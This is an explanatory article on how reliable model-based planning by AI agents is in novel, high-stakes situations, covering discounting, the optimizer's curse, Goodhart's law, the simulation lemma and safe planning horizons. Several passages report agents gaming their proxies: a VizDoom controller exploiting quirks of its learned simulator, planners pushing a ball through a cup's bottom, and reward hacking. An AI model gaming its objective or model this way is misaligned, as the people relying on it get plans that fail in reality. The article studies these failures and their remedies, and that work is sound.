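# Reliability of model-based planning by AI agents in novel, high-stakes situations

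## What does it mean for an AI agent to plan with a model?

In model-based planning, an AI agent predicts where each available course of action would lead, scores the predicted results and carries out the course with the best score. Many robots, self-driving cars and game-playing programs work like this, at least in part. So do some agents built on language models, which write out the likely effect of a command before issuing it. Because the agent chooses a plan by its predicted results, it can choose badly if the actual results would be different. This matters most when the situation is new and a mistake would have serious consequences.

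### A robot with two routes

A small example from *One-Off Decisions*, part of an online textbook at artint.info, illustrates most of the vocabulary. An office robot has to fetch the mail. It can take a short route past a staircase, where it may slip and fall, or a longer route that is slower but safer. *Evaluating a Decision Network*, a University of Waterloo lecture handout, values a quick trip at 10, a slow one at 6 and a trip that ends in severe damage at 0. The robot falls with probability q on the short route and never on the long one. The short route is then worth 10(1 − q) on average, which is more than 6 when q is below 0.4. With these values, the robot should take the short route even if its chance of falling is almost 40%.

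That looks reckless, and it is, because the calculation stops at the end of one trip. The standard framework for going further is the Markov decision process, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, build from five ingredients:

- *states*, the situations the agent can be in (for the robot, its position and whether it still works);
- *actions*, the moves open to it;
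- *transition probabilities*, written p(x′ | x, u), the chance that action u in state x leads to state x′;
- a *reward*, a number for each state and action;
- a *discount factor* γ, usually a little below 1, which shrinks later rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times its face value.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go the long way". The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from following it, which is the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over chance outcomes.

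Now suppose the robot fetches the mail every day, each day is one step, γ is 0.99, and a fall wrecks the robot for good. Always going the long way is worth 6/(1 − 0.99) = 600. Taking the short way today without falling brings 10 now plus 0.99 × 600 = 594 from taking the long way every day after, for a total of 604. A fall brings 0 today and on every later day. The short way is therefore better only if 604(1 − q) is more than 600, or q is below 1 in 151. The acceptable risk on the same stairs has dropped from 40% to about 0.7% because a fall now also prevents every later delivery.

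The number of later deliveries that count depends on γ. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which serves as a rough *effective horizon* of 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 10 steps for γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the same robot would tolerate a fall risk of up to 1 in 16. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of reinforcement-learning agents, calls agents with a higher γ far-sighted and those with a lower γ near-sighted. The effective horizon is only a rough measure because at γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps hold only about 63% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an exact version, the number of steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the weight, which is log ε / log γ, rounded up. For ε = 5%, that is 299 steps at γ = 0.99 and 29 at γ = 0.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the total is multiplied by 1 − γ, as in *A Model-Free Universal AI*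 (2026), then everything beyond that horizon, even a disaster, can change the value by at most ε.

### The planning loop

The *world model* predicts which state will follow if the agent takes a given action in a given state. The *planner* searches for the actions with the best predicted outcomes.

Suppose the robot stands at the junction where the two routes part. The planner proposes a sequence of moves, say forward, left, then forward past the stairs. The world model predicts the state after the first move, uses that prediction as the starting point for the second, and continues to the end of the sequence. This predicted series of states and moves is called an imagined trajectory, or rollout. The planner adds up the discounted rewards along it, does the same for other sequences, and chooses the sequence with the highest total. The robot makes only the first move of that sequence, observes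 where it has ended up, and plans again from there.

Executing one move and then planning again is called *replanning*, or model predictive control in control engineering. Gammelli and colleagues present it as a way to get feedback with little computation. Working out the best response to every possible state in advance usually takes too much computation, but solving a series of short planning problems does not, and each one starts from a fresh measurement. If a wheel slips and leaves the robot twenty centimetres to the left, the next plan starts from there. Replanning corrects an error only after it has appeared, so it does not prevent a fall if the fall is the first sign of the error.

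For small problems a planner can find the best policy exactly, by working backwards. The best value V* of a state x satisfies the Bellman equation,

V*(x) = max over u of [ R(x, u) + γ · Σ p(x′ | x, u) V*(x′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′. In words: the best an agent can do from here is to take the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted value of wherever it lands. The work grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, so planners for larger problems look a limited number of steps ahead.

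How far ahead a planner looks can change the plan it chooses. In a worked example from Gammelli and colleagues, an agent crosses a small network of points, and each link has a cost. A planner that looks three moves ahead finds a route that costs 19, while one that looks five moves ahead finds a detour that costs 18. A planner that stops early also needs some estimate of what lies beyond its last step. Without one, a three-step plan that leaves the robot rolling towards the stairs looks no worse than any other, because the fall would come on step four.

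### Where the model comes from

Designers can write the world model themselves. In Go, the rules determine exactly which position follows from each move, so a program that has the rules has a perfect model of the board, though not of its opponent. Go is unusual because its rules are the environment. Engineers use physics equations as models, and these are rarely perfect. For example, the equation of motion for a pendulum that a motor balances upright contains the sine of the angle from the vertical. Engineers often replace the sine with the angle itself, which makes the mathematics far easier but overstates the pull of gravity by half a percent at 10 degrees and by 21% at 60 degrees. Gammelli and colleagues warn that a controller built on such an approximation may perform poorly, or even destabilise the machine, far from the point where the approximation holds.

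The alternative is to learn the model from data. The agent acts for a while and records each transition: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. A training procedure then adjusts a function, typically a neural network, until its predicted next states are close to the recorded ones. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), requires more than prediction for a function to count as a world model. The function's predictions must depend on the agent's actions, so that one can ask what would have happened after a left turn instead of a right. It must also be able to predict many steps ahead by using its own output as input, and some decision must depend on it.

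Two systems from that survey use a learned model in different ways. Dreamer is a series of agents that compress observations, such as camera images, into an internal state, predict how each action changes that state, and improve their policy on imagined trajectories. Most of the planning therefore happens during training, and the finished policy acts without searching ahead. DeepMind's MuZero plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. Its model predicts rewards, values and promising moves, but not what the board or screen will look like, and MuZero searches through these predictions before each move.

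*Model-free* learning doesn't predict the next state. After enough trips, a model-free robot has learned one value for taking the short way from its current position and another for the long way, and it picks the way with the higher value. Each value depends on both the building's layout and the rewards, so if the mail moves to another room, the robot needs new trips to learn new values. A model-based robot can immediately score new routes using its existing model of the corridors. However, the model-free robot avoids *model exploitation*, which means choosing a policy because the world model wrongly rates it above a better one.

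Most real systems mix approaches. Dyna-Q, an early algorithm, updates a single table of action values from both real experience and transitions simulated by a learned model. The delivery robot in the artint.info textbook starts with knowledge from its designer, such as a map, and adds what it learns about the effects of its actions.

### Four kinds of novelty

"Novel" can mean several things for a planner, and more data of the old sort helps with some of them and not with others.

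The mildest case is an *unfamiliar state under the same dynamics*. For example, the robot enters a corridor it has never visited, but the floor, wheels and motors behave as usual. A good physics model works as well there as before. A learned model has to extrapolate from the corridors in its training data, which it may or may not do well.

With *changed dynamics*, a familiar place behaves differently. After cleaners wax the floor, the same command from the same spot sends the robot further than before, so p(x′ | x, u) itself has changed. Old records of that corridor now mislead the robot, and the more of them it has, the longer new observations take to outweigh them. Both of these cases are usually called *distribution shift*, which means a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used.

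A model can also *lack a variable that matters*. Every model leaves things out. Gammelli and colleagues note that software for driving through a city may need only the car's position, orientation and velocity, while a model of a racing car also needs to include the tyres and suspension. Suppose the robot's model leaves out wheel wear. The chance of a fall is 0.1% on good wheels and 5% on worn wheels, and the wheels are worn on one day in ten. The average risk in the records is then 0.59%, just under the limit of 1 in 151 (about 0.66%), so the robot takes the stairs route every day, even when its wheels are worn and the real risk is more than seven times the limit. More records of the same kind would only make the 0.59% estimate more precise.

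The remaining case involves *other agents who react to the plan*, as walls and waxed floors do not. People in the corridor wait for the robot at first, but start stepping out in front of it once they notice that it always brakes for them. The odds that someone steps out depend on the robot's whole policy as well as its present action, so a record of how people behaved around the old policy can go out of date as soon as the robot adopts a new one.

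### High stakes

Here, a situation is *high-stakes* when the possible loss is both large compared with ordinary gains and hard or impossible to undo. In an exercise from the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues, a drone crosses a grid near a storm. Each step short of the goal costs 1, and if the fuel runs out first, the drone crashes at a cost of 100. That loss is large but recoverable, because 100 is the price of a replacement, and an operator who pays it can carry on. The mail robot's fall is both large and permanent. The robot forfeits about 600 for the sake of an extra 4, and no later reward can make up for it, because the wrecked robot is in a *trap*, a state from which it cannot get back to where it could do well.

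High stakes also require a more accurate model. The robot can learn whether q is above or below 40% in a handful of trips, but it needs many more to learn whether q is above or below 1 in 151. If the true risk were 1%, which is too high, the robot would still have a 37% chance of completing 100 trips unharmed.

The usual planning objective is risk-neutral, meaning that it ranks policies by their average result. Gammelli and colleagues mention worst-case criteria as an alternative. A risk-neutral planner avoids the stairs only if its model predicts the fall with about the right probability and its reward function penalizes the fall by the right amount.

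### Two kinds of uncertainty

In the drone exercise, the storm overrides the drone's movement and pushes it in a random direction with probability exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the drone's distance from the storm's centre. With σ = 10, that probability is 61% at ten cells from the centre and 14% at twenty. The planner knows the formula, the centre and σ, but it cannot predict which way the next gust will blow. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, chance in the world itself, and more data does not reduce it. If the planner did not know where the storm's centre was, it would also face *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which a weather report would remove. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also treats stochasticity and uncertainty as separate challenges in learning a model.

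A single probability can hide the difference between known risk and ignorance. Suppose that the mail robot puts the chance of a fall at 0.5%. In one case, it knows the stairs well, and one trip in 200 ends in a fall. In another, it knows little about them, and it assigns a 95% chance to the stairs being harmless and a 5% chance to a loose tread that causes a fall on one trip in ten. The risk on a single trip is the same in both cases, but over a hundred trips the chance of at least one fall is 39% in the first case and about 5% in the second. Inspecting the tread beforehand would resolve the uncertainty only in the second case.

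An agent can represent epistemic uncertainty by keeping several models instead of one. In the scheme that Gammelli and colleagues describe, the agent uses Bayes' rule to work out how plausible each setting of the model's parameters is, given the data. It draws several plausible models, runs every candidate plan through all of them, averages each plan's predicted returns and executes the first action of the plan with the best average. Differences between the models reflect missing knowledge, and the spread of outcomes within any one model reflects chance. Averaging combines the two, so a planner that should treat them differently has to compare the models' predictions before averaging them.

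## Why does a planner tend to find the errors in its own model?

A planner chooses the plan with the highest predicted value. A plan can rank highest because it is good or because the world model overestimates its value. As the planner compares more plans, error tends to account for more of the top plan's predicted value, even if the errors are random and the model doesn't overrate any plan on average.

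### The best of many estimates

Suppose every plan is worth 0, and the model's estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 10 estimates is about 1.54 on average, the highest of 100 about 2.51 and the highest of 1,000 about 3.24. A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimate out of 1,000 therefore predicts a value of about 3.24 on average and gets 0. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in the context of decision analysis, where analysts rank alternatives by estimated value.

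The curse is weaker when the plans differ a lot in true value, because luck rarely decides which one is chosen. With two plans and the same errors as before, the chosen plan falls short of its estimate by 0.56 on average if the plans are equally good, by 0.21 if one is better by 2, and by 0.06 if one is better by 3. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some miscalculated numbers in their earlier paper, but this pattern held. The curse is also weaker when plans share their errors, because overrating every plan by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. If half of the error variance is common to all 1,000 plans, perhaps because they all start down the same corridor, the chosen plan looks worth 2.29 instead of 3.24.

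Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy, which pulls each estimate towards what one would have expected of such a plan beforehand. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, the correction is

corrected value = μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (estimate − μ),

where μ and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the plans' true values, and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. With μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the best of 1,000 plans looks worth 4.58 on average. The correction halves this to 2.29, which is what the plan really delivers on average. If σ is the same for every plan, the correction lowers expectations without changing the choice. Otherwise it can change the choice too. With the same μ and τ, an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6, so the second plan is the better bet.

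The remedy depends on accurate values of μ, τ and σ. If the planner assumes τ = 3 when τ is really 1, it corrects 4.58 only to 4.13, and most of the disappointment remains. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by someone who co-wrote a similar article published the following year, says that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates μ and τ from the whole collection of plans. This method still requires a fair idea of how large the errors are.

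### Plans outside the data

This section has so far mostly assumed that the model's errors are equally large for every plan. But a learned model is usually much less accurate in situations unlike its training data, which makes the problem worse.

Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 plans stay in familiar corridors. Each is worth 0, and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of only 0.1. The other 10 plans go where the model has no data. Each is worth −2, and the errors about them have a standard deviation of 3. The highest estimate will be about 0.3 among the familiar plans and about 2.6 among the unfamiliar ones. Roughly nine times in ten, the planner will choose an unfamiliar plan and lose 2, whereas choosing at random would lose only 0.02 on average. The Bayesian correction would help if the planner knew which estimates had the large errors, but shrinking all 1,000 by the same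 factor would not change their ranking.

A planner's tendency to find the errors in its own model is an instance of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarise. Each mechanism involves a proxy and a goal, which for a planner are a plan's predicted value and its real value.

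- In *regressional* Goodhart, proxy and goal are imperfectly correlated, so the winner on the proxy is partly lucky. The best of 1,000 equally noisy estimates is an example, and *Embedded Agency* suggests Bayes as the answer to it.
- In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation leads outside the range where the correlation held. The 10 unfamiliar plans are an example. This is harder to anticipate, because a weak search may stay within the familiar range and give no warning of what a stronger search will do.
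- In *causal* Goodhart, proxy and goal go together without one causing the other. If the mail robot's trips are faster when the lights are on, because people are then around to hold doors open, a plan to switch on the lights at night will not help.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone else games the proxy, for instance by learning what the robot's model overrates.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether a stronger search is useless or harmful depends on how often very large errors occur. The paper calls the law *weak* when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal and *strong* when it is harmful. Errors with a long-tailed distribution, in which huge values are rare but not negligible, favour the harmful outcome. In the example, the 10 unfamiliar plans give the errors such a tail. According to *The Strong,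 Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), earlier results depend on how thick this tail is relative to the tail of the real values. Roughly, a very high predicted value is still good evidence for a plan if very good plans are more common than very large errors.

### Exploits in learned simulators

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) contains a well-known demonstration in VizDoom, a research environment based on the video game Doom. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, which the agent has to dodge. A run lasts at most 2,100 time steps, about a minute, and the task counts as solved if the agent survives more than 750 steps on average.

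Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of an agent that moved at random. They trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the simulation formed by these networks, using an evolutionary search to adjust its 1,088 parameters so that it would survive as long as possible. The agent played the actual game only after this training.

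In early experiments, the search found a way of moving that, in some runs, kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. If a fireball did start to form, the agent could move in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in Doom itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) states that the agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". Ha and Schmidhuber also pointed out that the controller could read the simulation's hidden state, much like a player with access to the game engine's memory.

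They countered this by making the simulation more random. The second network predicts a probability distribution over next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw from it is. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread between runs after the ± sign.

| Temperature | In the simulation | In the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
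| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

The agents trained at the two lowest temperatures were nearly perfect in the simulation, but in the actual game they did slightly worse than a random policy, which survived for 210 steps. At a temperature of 0.10, however, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have scored close to 2,100. That result therefore doesn't really show a search finding an obscure error, and the movement tricks are better evidence that this happens.

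More randomness made such tricks harder to find. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the game than in the simulation and beat the top score of 820 on a public leaderboard. At 1.30, the simulation was so difficult that the agent learned less, although its results also varied less. Only tests in the actual game, where dying does no harm, showed which temperature was right.

*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues, 2021) compared learned models with a perfect one. The five tasks ran in a physics simulator, so the same replanning agent could plan with either the simulator itself or neural networks trained on 500 recorded episodes. On four of the tasks, the agent earned only slightly less reward with the learned models.

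One of those four was ball in a cup, in which the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The planner often produced plans that moved the ball into the cup through its bottom. The model had at least partly learned that the cup is solid, because it predicted collisions between ball and cup when the researchers ran it on a given sequence of actions. But during planning, the search found a sequence for which the model failed to predict the collision. The planner still produced such plans even though the agent replanned 100 times a second.

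In the fifth task, making a simulated humanoid stand, every learned model failed. The planner found actions that the model predicted would leave the humanoid floating in mid-air. Lutter and colleagues also compared the reward the planner predicted with the reward the agent received. The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator, but it often did with learned models, and at almost every time step for the humanoid. Lutter and colleagues note, however, that DreamerV2, an earlier system in the Dreamer series, had produced stable predictions for a humanoid, using far more data and a different kind of network.

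The experiment also showed that a model's average prediction error is a poor guide to how well a planner will perform with it. For ball in a cup, a model that predicted in steps of 1/25 of a second had about ten times the squared error of one with steps of 1/50 of a second, yet only the coarser model led to high rewards. This task depends much more on the fact that the ball cannot pass through the cup than on the ball's exact path after a bounce. Averaging the predictions of five networks doubled the reward on this task for one type of model, but Lutter and colleagues concluded that such ensembles are not enough to prevent planners from exploiting model errors.

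The same problem has occurred in physical robots. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, review a method called visual foresight. A robot arm pushes objects in a bin, learns to predict what its camera will show after each movement, and uses these predictions to plan. The method worked for tasks such as putting an apple on a plate and folding shorts, but its performance was inconsistent because planners exploited inaccuracies in the model and the reward function.

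### A theorem about imperfect models

These might all be faults of particular networks that a better network would not have. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, asked whether an imperfect model can avoid the problem at all. Write J(π) for the value of a policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) for its value in the model, with the same rewards in both. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

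J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In other words, the model ranks two policies in the wrong order. For the mail robot in the previous section, suppose that the true risk of a fall on the short route is 1% per trip, but the model's estimate is 0.5%. With a discount factor of 0.99, always taking the long route is worth 600. Always taking the short route is worth 666 in the model and 497 in reality, so an error of half a percentage point in a single probability reverses the ranking.

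The theorem excludes two special cases. A model or environment is *trivial* if all policies have the same value in it. A model is *equivalent* to the environment if it ranks all policies correctly, even if its predicted values are wrong. Every other model is exploitable if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some random policy and every policy with slightly different probabilities. A random policy might, for example, take the stairs 30% of the time.

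Many natural sets of policies meet this condition. Examples include all policies that depend only on the current state, all policies whose value is within a fixed margin of the best, and all policies that take one action at least, say, 99% of the time in each state. Restricting the planner to good or nearly deterministic policies therefore does not rule out a reversed ranking.

The proof compares the gradients of J and Ĵ, which are the directions in which real and predicted value rise fastest. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so it changes smoothly as those probabilities change. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy π in the open set, then some small change v to the action probabilities raises J and lowers Ĵ. For a small enough ε, the model therefore ranks the policies π + εv and π −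 εv in the wrong order. Otherwise, the gradients point in the same direction throughout the open set. Because the value functions are ratios of polynomials, this must then hold well beyond the open set too, and Ĵ rises whenever J does. The model is then equivalent to the environment, which is one of the cases excluded at the start.

The theorem proves less than the paper's title might suggest. The distance ε can be arbitrarily small, so the two policies may be almost identical, and choosing the wrong one may lose almost no value. If both policies are within 1 of the best real value, the mistake loses at most 1. The theorem also doesn't imply that a planner will choose a wrongly ranked policy. The policy that is best in the model may also be best in reality, with the reversal among policies that the planner would never pick. The selection argument from earlier in this section is still needed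 to explain why a search would tend to end up at an error.

The size of a reversal also varies a lot. In two examples with three states, where the total reward is at most 10, the largest margin by which model and environment disagreed in both directions was 0.66 for one model and 4.35 for the other. The model with the larger reversal had the smaller maximum error in its transition probabilities. Another theorem in the paper limits the size of reversals when the effective horizon is short.

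### How this differs from reward hacking

The definition is modelled on one that Skalse and colleagues gave in 2022 for *reward hacking*, in which the predicted outcomes are right but the reward function does not match what the designers want. They also proved the corresponding theorem for reward functions. Their proof relies on value being linear in the rewards. For example, doubling the reward for one room doubles that room's contribution to the total. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because a change to the first step also changes which states the agent can reach later. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore uses the gradient argument, which works for both rewards and transition probabilities.

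One can restate any case of model exploitation as reward hacking by keeping the two policies and choosing a suitable second reward function, but some cases of reward hacking can't be restated as model exploitation. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing a left button and another rewards pressing a right one. Switching between them reverses the ranking of "always press left" and "always press right". No error about the dynamics could do that, because the agent is rewarded for the button it presses, whatever state follows.

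Giving the planner a short list of policies may avoid the theorem, since a finite list contains no open set. For reward functions, a result by Skalse and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. Given almost any finite list, there is a second reward function that ranks the policies slightly differently without reversing any pair, for instance by treating two of them as equal. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues found a counterexample to the same guarantee for world models, but in it every possible model ranks the three listed policies correctly, so no model is exploitable. Short lists may well be safer in practice, but nobody has yet found a general condition for when they are.

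### Reducing exploitation

The most direct remedy is to let the agent try its plan, record what happens, retrain the model on the new data and plan again. Ha and Schmidhuber describe such a loop for harder tasks. An agent that tried to make fireballs vanish in the actual game would get hit, and the next version of the model could learn from that. Their own tasks were simple enough to need only one round, so they did not test how well repeated rounds remove exploits.

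The source of the new data matters. When Lutter and colleagues trained a model only on random movements of a cart with a pole attached, the planner could swing the pole up but not balance it, because the data contained no states near the balanced position. The agent also usually has to act on an error before new data can correct it. This is acceptable in a video game, but not when the error could cause a fall down the stairs.

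A planner can also search less thoroughly. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare exploitation to overfitting in statistics, where a very flexible curve fits the noise in the data as well as the pattern. They proved that if a planner considers only a restricted set of policies, its loss compared with the best policy of all is at most

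(loss from leaving out better policies) + 2 × (largest error in the model's value for any remaining policy).

A smaller set makes the first term larger and the second smaller, so the best size is usually somewhere in the middle.

Arumugam and colleagues tested three ways of restricting the search. The first, following Jiang and colleagues (2015), was to plan with a lower discount factor than the true one. In randomly generated problems with ten states and a true discount factor of 0.99, intermediate values worked best, and the best value was higher when the model had more data. The second was to plan as if the agent would sometimes act at random, which gave a very similar pattern. The third was to limit the size of the neural network that represented the policy. They tested this in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, using networks with 1 to 2,000 hidden units. Larger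 networks kept scoring better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 units they did worse in the actual game.

A lower discount factor protects the planner from some errors in the model, but it also makes the planner ignore most of the harm from a permanent loss, which is a serious problem in high-stakes decisions. This is why the mail robot tolerated a much higher risk of a fall with a discount factor of 0.9 than with 0.99. Other methods keep the horizon unchanged and penalise plans that enter regions where the model is uncertain.

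*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) tries to repair the model itself without further trials in the real environment. A person sees two short predicted sequences and chooses the more physically realistic one. Training then adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the chosen sequence. The question has to be about realism. In a maze, someone asked which sequence does better at the task might prefer one that reaches the goal sooner by passing through a wall, and that answer would reinforce the error.

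Comparisons of this kind carry little information. Training a model from scratch took about a million comparisons to match the result from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore starts from an existing model and draws most of its comparisons from situations where several versions of the model disagree. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of transitions the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, against 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly. In 20-by-20 mazes, the share rose from 87.9% to 94.9%, against 93.2% with evenly spread comparisons. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, evenly spread comparisons made the model worse, while RENEW improved it.

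In these experiments, a program that knew the true dynamics answered the questions in place of people, and the environments were small. The researchers measured prediction error and uncertainty but not whether a planner did better with the repaired model, and Lutter and colleagues had found that better predictions don't always lead to better planning. People are probably good at spotting a ball that passes through a cup or an agent that walks through a wall. But they could not correct the mail robot's estimate of its fall risk this way, because trips with and without a fall both look realistic, whether the true risk is 0.5% or 1%.

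## How much does a small model error cost over a long plan?

An error of half a percentage point in one probability reversed the mail robot's ranking of its two routes. The error had such a large effect because it recurred in every trip the robot imagined. The harm such an error can do depends on its size, how many steps count, and whether the agent can recover after things go wrong.

### The simulation lemma

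The standard result is the *simulation lemma*, from Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on efficient exploration. It compares the reward a single policy earns in the real environment with the reward it earns in the model. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model predicts them correctly. For a given state and action, the *total variation distance* between the real and predicted next states is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If the robot falls on 1% of trips and the model predicts no falls, the distance is 0.01. Let δ be the largest such distance over all states and actions.

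The usual proof looks one step ahead. No policy can earn more than 1/(1−γ) in total. At the first step, the model puts at most a share δ of the probability in the wrong place, which costs at most all of the later value, γ/(1−γ). Then the same problem starts again, discounted by γ. If G is the largest possible gap between predicted and real value,

G ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γG, and therefore G ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that this overcounts. It adds a fresh share δ of misplaced probability at every step, and after enough steps the total exceeds 100%. They track what remains correct instead. Imagine the policy running in reality and in the model side by side. The two runs can stay together with probability at least 1 − δ after one step and at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. While they are together, they earn the same rewards.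 Once they separate, the worst case is that one earns 1 at every step and the other earns 0. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ. Discounting these differences and adding them up gives

G ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)) = γδ / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−δ))).

For δ = 0.01, the two bounds are as follows.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Older bound on the gap | Lobel and Parr's bound |
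|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the older bound is ten times the highest possible value, so it is uninformative. The newer bound cannot be improved, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. In their example, one state gives a reward of 1 per step and another gives 0. The agent stays in the rewarding state forever in the model, but in the real environment it moves to the zero-reward state with probability δ at each step and never gets out. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the agent expects a total discounted reward of 100 and gets about 50 on average.

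The lemma's worst case is therefore one where a slip traps the agent in a bad state. If the agent instead returned to the good state one step after each slip, it would lose only about 1 out of 100 with the same error of 0.01.

The gap also grows quickly with the length of the plan. For an undiscounted plan of H steps, Lobel and Parr's bound is H − (1 − (1−δ)ᴴ)/δ, which is close to δH²/2 when δH is small. With δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.44 over 10 steps and at most 36.6 over 100 steps, which is more than eighty times as large.

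G bounds the model's error on a single policy, but a planner chooses between policies. The model may underrate the best policy and overrate the chosen one, so the planner's loss can be as large as the sum of the two errors, which is at most 2G. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, 2G is 99.5 out of a possible 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example in which the loss is G. One action is safe, another leads to a trap with probability δ, and the model swaps the two. The planner therefore always picks the dangerous action, and with the same γ and δ it gets about 50 instead of 100.

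### A safe horizon

The same paper uses Lobel and Parr's bound to work out how far ahead an agent can plan before large reversals become possible. A reversal larger than ε means that reality prefers one policy by more than ε while the model prefers the other by more than ε. The model's errors on the two policies then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them is larger than ε. If G is at most ε, this cannot happen. Solving G = ε for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) gives the *safe horizon*:

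H(ε, δ) = [ 1 + ε + √( (1−ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

For ε = 1, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of δ = 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and δ = 0.0001 allows 101. To plan about ten times as far, an agent needs a model with one hundredth of the error. The paper also gives a simpler, slightly stricter rule of keeping the effective horizon below √(ε/δ).

The mail robot has an effective horizon of 100 and rewards of up to 10, so ε = 1 corresponds to 10 on its scale. Ruling out reversals larger than 10 would require a δ of about 0.0001. Estimating a fall risk of around 1% with a standard error of 0.0001 takes nearly a million trips, and about 10,000 of them would end in a fall.

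This is a worst-case requirement, and actual reversals are often much smaller. When the robot put the fall risk at 0.5% instead of 1%, the short route came out 66 better than the long one in its model but was actually 103 worse. An error of that size could in principle have caused a reversal of about 330. The theorem also depends on the largest error anywhere, including in states the agent rarely visits, and nobody knows how large that error is for a learned model.

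Total variation distance also does not suit robots whose positions vary continuously. If a model predicts one exact position and the robot ends up a millimetre away, the predicted and actual outcomes do not overlap, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε. The distance between the predicted and real states is a more useful measure. For dynamics that can amplify a deviation only by a limited factor at each step, Lobel and Parr cite a 2018 analysis by Asadi and colleagues as the closest to their own. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by L and adds a new error of 1 millimetre. After 50 steps, the prediction is off by 1 centimetre if L = 0.9, by 5 centimetres if L = 1, and by nearly 1.2 metres if L = 1.1. This growth is known as *compounding error*. A robot that balances on two wheels has an L above 1 unless its controller steadies it, so long predictions for such machines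 quickly become inaccurate.

Long predictions can also lose useful information. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* measured this in a driving task with a small classifier that reads task-relevant information from the model's internal state. The classifier scored 0.85 on states informed by real observations and 0.71 after 15 imagined steps, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Planning less far

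If long predictions are unreliable, an agent can rely on shorter ones, for example by planning with a discount factor (γ) lower than the true one, as Arumugam and colleagues did. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) explains why this helps when data are scarce. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so errors about the dynamics cannot change the choice. As γ rises, more policies could be best under some possible dynamics. With 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies can be best once γ is close enough to 1. Random errors in the model can then make many more policies wrongly look best.

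Jiang and colleagues also proved a bound on the loss. Like the one by Arumugam and colleagues, it is the sum of a term for the loss from the restriction and a term for errors in the model, but it is too loose for choosing γ. With a true discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1, 10 states, 2 actions and 20 samples of each action in each state, the bound at 95% confidence is at least 99 whatever the choice of γ, while the largest possible loss is 100.

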